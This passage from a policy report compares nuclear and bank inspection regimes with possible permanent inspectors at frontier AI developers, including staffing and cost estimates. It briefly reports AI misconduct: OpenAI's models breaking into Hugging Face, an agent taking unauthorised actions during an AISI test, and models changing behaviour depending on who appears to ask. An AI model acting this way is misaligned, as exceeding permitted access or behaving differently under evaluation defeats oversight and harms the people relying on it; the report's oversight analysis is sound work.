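Resident inspection therefore began before the industry's best-known American accident. Its history gives the recency explanation some support, because the NRC improved its methods after years of experience with travelling inspectors. But the industry was inspected from the start. No company could run a commercial reactor without a federal licence, and licence holders had to accept inspection.

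### What the residents do

Resident inspectors visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed earlier problems. They also hear safety concerns directly from employees, according to the NRC.

A federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires nuclear plants to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's, once they have passed security and radiation checks. The company must provide a free office where nobody can see or overhear them, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Apollo's team at OpenAI has much less freedom to talk to staff.

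To keep residents from growing too close to the plant, the NRC moves them after seven years at most. It also makes them disclose existing relationships with plant staff and discourages them from joining employees' social activities. In late 2022 the NRC had about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. The posts can be hard to fill, and seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent staffing in 2025, according to the NRC.

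Specialists from the regional offices inspect subjects that need more expertise, such as engineering, radiation protection and security. According to NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the engineering inspections at the start of 2026 consisted of one large team inspection of 490 hours and three smaller ones of 210 hours each at every site over four years, an average of 280 hours a year.

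The same paper contains some evidence that daily presence matters. NRC staff reviewed ten years of findings from the procedure that checks whether plants identify and correct their own problems. Of 972 findings, 12 ranked above the lowest level of significance, and none of the 12 came from the team inspection held every two years. The staff concluded that inspectors were more likely to find significant problems during daily work and when following up particular issues. However, residents also have many more days to find problems, so the comparison does not show that they are more effective per hour than specialists.

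### From a finding to a shutdown

The NRC grades findings by colour. For many of them, it estimates how much the problem raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core:

| Colour | Increase in yearly probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

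The company must correct even minor violations. White or worse findings can move a reactor into a category that brings extra inspections and meetings with senior officials, and the NRC can ultimately order a shutdown. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the best category for 2025 and the other five were in the next one.

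Resident inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while residents worked at the plant. The NRC had wanted plants at risk of this kind of leak to carry out inspections by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the owner's costs had influenced that decision.

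### Fees and shorter inspections

The law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, excluding certain activities, from the companies it regulates. The figures below come from the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

| Item | Fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|
| Total budget | $971.5 million |
| To be recovered through fees | $818.9 million (84%) |
| Yearly fee per operating reactor | $5,554,000 |
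| Yearly fee including spent fuel storage | $5,879,000 |
| Hourly charge for inspections and reviews | $337 |

Plants pay the hourly charges on top of the yearly fee. A typical site with two reactors received about 2,018 hours of direct inspection a year before the latest changes, which would cost about $680,000 at the hourly rate. Preparing for inspections and writing reports would add to this, but inspection is still a small part of what a plant pays. The fees also support research, computer systems and the agency's office move.

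On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to cut inspection hours. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security, the plan reduces yearly hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. NRC staff had proposed 1,245 hours a year, but the commissioners kept one team inspection that the staff wanted to drop. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, puts that inspection at 35 hours a year, so the total should be about 1,280. Each site keeps its two resident inspectors.

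The NRC staff argued that plants had become safer while inspection hours had barely changed. Events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years, and emergency shutdowns by about half. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* supports cutting inspection but says the NRC should be able to increase it again if safety declines significantly.

This is a reasonable case for dropping inspections that rarely find anything. But the improvement happened under the longer inspections, which may have contributed to it, and the staff admitted that they could not calculate how many hours were needed. They also warned that smaller teams might miss hidden design faults and notice signs of decline later. The cuts were also partly political, because President Trump had ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. Nilsen reported for CNN that the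 cuts could lead to more self-policing.

### The industry's own inspectors

Nuclear companies already police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities founded it in 1979, after the official inquiry into Three Mile Island recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence" (quoted by GAO). Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

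INPO monitors operating data and sends teams, including staff from other companies' plants, to examine each site. It grades plants from 1 (the best) to 5 and keeps the grades private. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that this process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

Operators accept such intrusion partly because a meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Peer pressure also helps. Chief executives must attend a meeting where they discuss the plants' evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive whose plant does badly therefore has to face competitors whose business it endangers.

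Operators also have financial reasons to meet INPO's standards. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so practices that prevent shutdowns can pay for themselves. Insurers also consider INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Privacy makes operators more willing to be frank, but it means the public can't tell whether INPO is too lenient.

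INPO has worked best when a regulator has backed it. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant had not changed enough. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management culture had to change, and the chief executive stepped down the next year.

INPO is not fully independent either. A plant's owner does not control INPO, but utility executives sit on its board. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a council that includes outsiders, but the council only gives advice.

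Some newer companies are less interested. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Several of the others told Camacho they might join later, and INPO's methods were designed for large conventional reactors. But companies that have not yet built a plant also have less to lose from someone else's accident. AI developers may feel that they, too, have less to lose, since customers kept using other companies' products after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

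### Examiners inside the largest banks

Congress created national banks and their federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), in the same law in 1863, so these banks did not operate for decades without inspection either. Examiners now work most intensively at the largest ones. According to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight most important banking groups. The OCC also had its own examiners, including about 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012.

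Examiners spend most of their time reading internal reports, some of which arrive daily. They meet everyone from directors to technical specialists and can demand almost any document. Each year they plan which subjects to examine in depth. They also compare how several banks handle the same risk, which helps them notice when one bank's explanation is unusual.

Examiners send the bank formal findings with a deadline for fixing each problem, and rate its condition from 1 to 5. If it does not improve, the supervisor can restrict its business, fine it, remove managers or, in extreme cases, take away its charter. Most of this happens in private, to avoid causing a bank run and to encourage the bank to be open with examiners.

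The OCC gets its money from banks, not Congress. Twice a year, it charges each bank a fee based on the bank's size, with a surcharge for banks in poor condition. The Federal Reserve pays its examiners from its own income. It also charges the largest banking groups for supervising them, but it must pass that money to the Treasury.

These fees are safer than letting a company pay an auditor it has chosen, but American banks have some choice of supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and relied on fees from a few large lenders. One of those lenders, Washington Mutual, collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. A levy on AI developers would need to avoid making supervisors compete for fees.

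### Checking the banks' models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. Under guidance from 2011, staff who had not built a model were supposed to validate it. They checked whether its theory and data made sense, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. Examiners read a sample of the validation reports, usually without rebuilding the models themselves. They asked whether the validators had enough skill and authority to object, and checked that the bank had corrected the faults the validators found.

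Comparing predictions with results works well when there are plenty of results. Suppose a model predicts that a bank's trading losses will exceed $50 million on 1 per cent of days. In a year of 250 trading days, that should happen two or three times. If it happens ten times, the model is almost certainly wrong. Nobody can use this method to test a prediction that an AI system will cause a catastrophe once in a thousand years.

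Validation can also fail through ordinary mistakes. In January 2012 JPMorgan's own reviewers approved a new model for a trading unit in London, and the unit's reported risk fell by about half. One of the model's spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated market movements. The unit lost about $6.2 billion that year. The OCC's examiners knew about the new model but did not challenge it in time.

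On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version excludes generative AI and AI agents (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026) because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still appears to cover older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score borrowers. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

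The agencies will no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. Examiners can still object if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains.

The exclusion of generative AI is one of the clearest examples of regulators citing newness as a reason not to extend inspection. The agencies could have kept the general principle that someone other than the developer should test a model before a bank relies on it, even though it would be premature to prescribe detailed tests for chatbots. They plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, so the gap may be temporary.

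### Silicon Valley Bank

Inspectors at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) saw many of its problems but did not make the bank fix them in time. Its customers were mostly technology companies with deposits far above the insured limit, and it had put much of their money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

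The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. In late 2021 examiners had found serious weaknesses in SVB's plans for a sudden loss of deposits, but they still rated the bank satisfactory in that area. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 they noticed problems with how it managed the risk of rising interest rates, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were preparing to lower the related rating when the bank failed. By then it had 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

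SVB had also changed one of its models after it showed, in April 2022, that rising interest rates could hurt the bank more than its own limits allowed. Managers assumed, on weak evidence, that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it.

According to the review, examiners had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, who led the review, had become the Federal Reserve's head of supervision only in July 2022, so he was partly judging his predecessor's policies. SVB had tripled in size in two years and was not one of the eight groups with the largest examiner teams. More examiners might have helped a little, but the existing ones already knew enough to demand that the bank fix its problems faster.

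Automatic penalties could reduce such delays, but their effectiveness depends on what triggers them. Since 1991, American law has required supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls too low. But SVB's official capital looked healthy because accounting rules let it leave out most of the losses on its bonds.

### What would suit AI developers

Resident inspection is expensive per company, so it works best in industries with few companies. The essay on continuous supervision counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, fewer than the eight banking groups. Permanent inspectors could also follow how developers train and use models between launches, which is also the main argument for embedded evaluators.

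Inspectors also need a legal right to see records and talk to staff without the company's permission. The NRC's rules on private offices and unannounced visits could apply to AI developers with few changes. Rotating inspectors would be harder, because few people have the skills and a new inspector would need time to learn a developer's systems. A limit of two or three years at one developer might suit AI better than the NRC's seven, since an inspector's knowledge of old systems would soon become less useful.

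The essay argues that AI inspectors would rarely need to be on site, since most of the evidence is digital. That is probably right for reading logs and reports. But employees may speak more freely to someone they see every day, and examining a model's weights at the developer's office reduces the risk that the weights are stolen.

Resident inspectors would also need support from specialists. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes resident examiners at each developer and separate federal teams that would each test all developers for one kind of risk, such as biological weapons. The NRC divides its work in a similar way. Separate teams would also make capture less likely, because the specialists would not spend years with one company.

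The NRC's detailed procedures would transfer less well to AI. A reactor changes slowly, and engineers broadly agree on how to estimate the probability of core damage. An AI developer may replace its main model several times a year, and nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous a model is. Colour grades based on uncertain tests would look more precise than they were. Bank supervision is a better example, because examiners concentrate on how a company manages risk and can change their questions as its products change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise recommends regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating individual models.

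This flexibility leaves much to examiners' private judgement, which can lead to delay, as the SVB case shows. Written deadlines for serious findings would help, as would a rule requiring a senior official to explain in writing why the supervisor let a deadline pass.

The largest difference is that American AI developers have no licence that a supervisor could take away. Peter Wills, quoted in the essay, suggests that supervisors should be able to "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the release of a frontier model. Congress could grant those powers without creating a licence, but powers over releases would not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

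Bank regulators use a milder penalty that might work in both cases. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing. It kept the limit until June 2025, while the bank continued to serve its customers. A supervisor could similarly let an AI developer keep selling its existing models but forbid it to train a more powerful one until it corrected a serious fault.

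## The staff and money that AI inspection would need

Few organisations employ people who can inspect a frontier AI developer. The table covers three public bodies, three evaluators that work inside OpenAI or Anthropic, and AVERI, which promotes audits but does not perform them.

| Body | Money | Staff | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £66 million a year from taxes | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | None |
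| CAISSI, the American centre formerly called CAISI | $10 million a year from taxes | Enough money for about 29 people | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025 | Can evaluate models and fine developers |
| METR | Donations | Six at Anthropic, and others elsewhere | None |
| Apollo Research | Developers' fees and donations | Six on its pilot at OpenAI | None |
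| Transluce | Donations; no fee from OpenAI | One team for its pilot at OpenAI | None |
| AVERI | Seeking $13 million from donors for two years | 14 planned | None |

The British figures come from AISI, which also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. Its budget is about $89 million at October's exchange rate, almost nine times CAISI's. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year.

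The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates CAISSI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The loan period ended in September, which may explain why more recent reports give $10 million. The estimate of 29 people assumes that each costs about $350,000 a year, IFP's figure for salary, benefits, offices and other overheads.

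The EU AI Office's staff include lawyers, economists and administrators, and they work on many things besides frontier models. But the office has legal powers that Britain's AISI lacks. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models.

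That weakness became obvious in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, during which a larger budget would not have helped.

### CAISSI and the White House

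The American centre, CAISI, has lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, its parent agency, is now also the centre's acting director. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In November the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

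The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. An earlier explanation appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move CAISSI's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. Three senior officials were to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both to help manage the centre.

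Better coordination is a reasonable aim, because a warning about a dangerous model is useless unless it reaches someone who can act on it. But the White House also negotiates with the developers and wants America to stay ahead of China, so it has reasons to dislike a finding that would delay an American model. No public evidence shows that it has changed a finding, though outsiders would have little chance of noticing without published reports.

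A law could protect the centre better than an informal understanding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Congress could add a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish results, except secrets that would help an attacker. The centre would still depend on developers' consent, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as relying on voluntary agreements and standards.

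### What limits growth

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. Research engineers at leading developers could already earn $300,000 or more that year, excluding shares. Kahn reports that developers often hire away the few people who have both technical skill and knowledge of governance. IFP recommends using special hiring rules to pay senior researchers above the normal limit.

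AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Some researchers evidently accept lower pay for interesting work, early access to models or a chance to influence policy. A government that offers none of these would have to pay more.

Another obstacle is that many qualified people own shares in AI companies. American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their investments, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Anthropic's planned listing would make selling easier for its former staff. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. These rules would make inspectors more independent but shrink the pool of candidates, at least at first.

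Classified work further shrinks the pool of qualified inspectors. A security clearance can take many months and usually requires citizenship, which excludes many of the foreign researchers in American AI. Most inspectors would not need a clearance, because they could examine a company's safety practices without seeing secrets about weapons.

The work also requires a wide range of skills. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody else can audit that role. This seems too strict for permanent teams, since specialists could move between companies as they do between nuclear plants. But he is right that a team of only machine-learning researchers could easily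 miss a fault in computer security or in how managers make decisions.

Inspection would need far fewer processors than developers use to train large models. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced processors. Meta trained one of its 2024 models on 16,000. At an assumed rent of $5 per processor per hour, running the evaluation cluster all year would cost $5.6 million to $22.4 million.

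Secure premises are harder to get. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and an inspectorate that held copies from several developers would be a very attractive target for foreign spies. FAS therefore wants a facility that is cut off from the internet and could resist attacks by the most capable governments. It estimates that setting up its enlarged American centre would cost $155 million to $275 million. Inspectors could avoid much of this by examining weights at the developer's offices, but they would then depend on the developer's equipment.

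Testers also have to keep the models from escaping. In October AISI described new security measures for its tests, after an agent took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test. Small evaluators that run similar tests will need similar protection but have less money for it.

### What AI could do for inspectors

AI can already do some of the most tedious inspection work. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. An AI system could read all of it and pass the doubtful cases to a person. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise documents too sensitive to share and to continuously monitor a model's behaviour for changes.

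Better statistical methods can also save computing. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which ends a test once the result is precise or stable enough and continues where uncertainty is high. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent attempts, the standard error of the measured share is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). To reduce that error to 2 percentage points, a tester needs about 625 attempts if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 225 if it succeeds a tenth of the time. A tester who always runs 625 wastes almost two-thirds of the attempts in the second case.

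Shared software reduces startup costs. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. A new evaluator can spend its money on designing tests instead of rebuilding the same tools.

Automation would help much less with interviews. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as an auditor with none. AI might make that many documents manageable, but it cannot win the trust of an employee who is afraid to talk. A person also has to take responsibility for the conclusion, particularly if it could delay a release or lead to a lawsuit.

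Using one AI system to inspect another also carries risks. The investigators at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 found that their AI agents were often unreliable. The model best able to read a developer's files may be the developer's own, which makes it an awkward choice for an independent inspection. Researchers at Transluce found that models can also change their behaviour depending on who appears to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have identified the person. Running automated tests thousands of times would not reveal the problem if every run looked like a test.

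### Permanent teams at six developers

The following estimates are this report's own. They use two formulas:

- Staff = sites × inspectors per site + shared specialists
- Yearly cost = staff × full cost per person + computing

The six sites are the companies that signed the White House accord. In the low case, each company would have six inspectors, the size of METR's team at Anthropic. In the high case, each would have 20, the upper end of the range for the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banking groups in 2014. Managers, support staff and specialists in subjects such as biology and computer security would work across all six companies, and the numbers of these shared staff are assumptions.

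The low case uses IFP's figure of $350,000 per person. AVERI's fundraising target works out to about $464,000 per person per year ($13 million divided by 14 people and two years), though this covers all its expenses. The high case assumes $600,000 per person, to allow for salaries closer to what developers pay. Computing costs are taken from the range calculated above. The last column shows the total when one assumption is set to its high value and the others are kept low.

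| Assumption | Low | High | Total if only this is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors per developer | 6 | 20 | $56 million |
| Shared specialists and support | 24 | 80 | $46 million |
| Full cost per person | $350,000 | $600,000 | $42 million |
| Computing | $5.6 million | $22.4 million | $43 million |
| **Total staff** | **60** | **200** | |
| **Total yearly cost** | **$27 million** | **$142 million** | |

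The number of inspectors at each developer has the largest effect on the total cost. Pay matters almost as much if the other values are high, because the higher salary then goes to 200 people instead of 60.

The range looks plausible beside other estimates, although they cover somewhat different work. IFP thinks CAISSI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its tasks and $84 million for all of them. FAS proposes $67 million to $155 million a year and 80 to 150 technical staff. Neither estimate is neutral, because both organisations want a larger centre and IFP consulted evaluators who could benefit from one. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, which matches the low total here. But CAISSI has many duties besides inspection, such as assessing foreign models, so that sum would not pay for permanent teams as well.

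The estimate could be too low because it assumes one main site per company, but Google's AI researchers work in both California and London. It also leaves out the cost of a secure facility and the time developers' staff would spend answering questions. The estimate could be too high for Nvidia, which mainly makes chips and might need a smaller inspection team.

Even the high total is small for these companies. Divided equally, it comes to about $24 million each, which is less than 0.05 per cent of the roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue that Fortune reported for OpenAI in December. Each developer would pay as much as the owner of four or five nuclear reactors pays in yearly federal fees. In the low case, each would pay a little less than the fee for one reactor.

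Price is not a reasonable ground for developers to reject permanent inspection. Their senior engineers' time and possible release delays could cost them far more than the inspectors' salaries, but an inspectorate could limit those costs by setting itself fixed deadlines for its questions.

### Yearly tests of AI in hospitals

Hospitals differ because there are thousands of them and each needs only a little inspection. The estimate covers predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, whose mistakes could seriously harm a patient. For each tool, an analyst would extract a year of patient records, agree with doctors on what counts as a correct prediction, compare the tool's scores with what happened to the patients, and check the results for different patient groups. The hospital would then adjust the alert threshold or stop using the tool.

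The United States has roughly 5,000 general hospitals. If 71 per cent use predictive AI, as in the 2024 survey, about 3,550 would need testing. An analyst works about 220 days a year, so 15 days of testing at one hospital would take about 7 per cent of an analyst's working year. The full cost per person is lower than at AI developers because the skills required are less scarce. Computing adds 8 per cent to staff costs, a figure taken from IFP. The other values are assumptions.

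| Assumption | Low | High | Total if only this is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk tools per hospital | 3 | 8 | $145 million |
| Working days per test | 5 | 15 | $162 million |
| Shared specialists | 25 | 150 | $85 million |
| Full cost per person | $200,000 | $350,000 | $101 million |
| **Total staff** | **267** | **2,086** | |
| **Total yearly cost** | **$58 million** | **$789 million** | |

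This range is much wider, mainly because nobody has published good figures on how many high-risk tools a typical hospital uses or how long a proper test takes. The number of days per test has the largest effect on the estimate. A pilot in 50 varied hospitals would narrow the range considerably and would cost only about $11 million, even at the high values.

Automation could save more at hospitals than at the AI developers. Many hospitals use the same few records systems, so one program could extract the data and do the calculations at hundreds of sites. If it halved the days per test, the high total would fall from $789 million to about $423 million. Cutting the permanent inspectors' work at the developers by a quarter would reduce the high total there from $142 million to about $124 million.

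The cost per hospital ranges from about $16,000 to $222,000 a year. Almost any hospital could afford the low figure, but the high one could pay for one or two nurses at a small rural hospital. The national total would be, at most, almost twice the base revenue the FDA expects from all its device fees, but only about 0.05 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that Americans spent on hospital care in 2023. Some of this spending would not be new, because many hospitals already test their models.

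Even with enough money, a small hospital would have too few cases to measure precisely how well its software works. Suppose it has 20 sepsis cases in a year and the software catches 12 of them, or 60 per cent. By the usual approximation, the true rate could plausibly be from 39 to 81 per cent. With 500 cases and the same catch rate, the range would be 56 to 64 per cent. Small hospitals would therefore have to combine their records with those of similar hospitals, and they would need agreements on privacy and a shared definition of sepsis to do so.

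A regional team serving many hospitals would be more independent than a hospital's own analysts because it would not work for the managers who bought the software. It could also compare results between hospitals.

### What money can buy within a year

More money could produce some inspection quickly. A government could rent computing, pay existing evaluators to extend their work, and hire specialist firms for security tests. IFP points out that the Commerce Department could begin without waiting for Congress, because NIST largely decides how to spend its research account of about $1.1 billion. Other agencies could also lend staff to CAISSI. The low estimate for inspecting the six developers is only 60 people, fewer than AISI's technical staff.

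But if all the institutions raise pay at once, they will spend much of the extra money hiring the same people from one another. If METR lost staff to CAISSI, for example, the world would have no more inspectors than before. Miles Brundage suggested to Kahn that teams could combine people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities. That would add inspectors fastest, since an experienced auditor could begin interviewing managers while researchers tested the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri estimate that Britain's AI assurance industry employs 12,500 people. Some of them could learn to test frontier models, though most have probably never done so.

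Training takes longer, and the planners allow for this in their timetables. FAS expected its proposed centre to recruit its technical staff 12 to 18 months after starting, and to begin building its secure facility in the same period. IFP expects an initial round of hiring to build tests, after which engineers could move to other work because the tests would remain usable for many years. That seems optimistic for frontier models, since a test that is too hard for one generation can be easy for the next.

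Standards have taken longer still. The first harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act came more than three years after the Commission's request. Extra money could pay for experiments and experts' time, but the experts would still have to agree on a standard. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation body then certify those firms. This could give buyers a list of competent inspectors while some technical questions remain open.

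Drafting legal powers costs little, but legislators have to pass them. The Commons committee recommends filling ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any right to see models, duty to report incidents or power to stop a release. Britain, like the EU, would struggle to enforce such powers against companies that do most of their work in America.

Trust in inspectors depends partly on whether they publish findings that their funders and the companies dislike. CAISSI could start rebuilding that trust within weeks, at almost no cost, by publishing its reports again.
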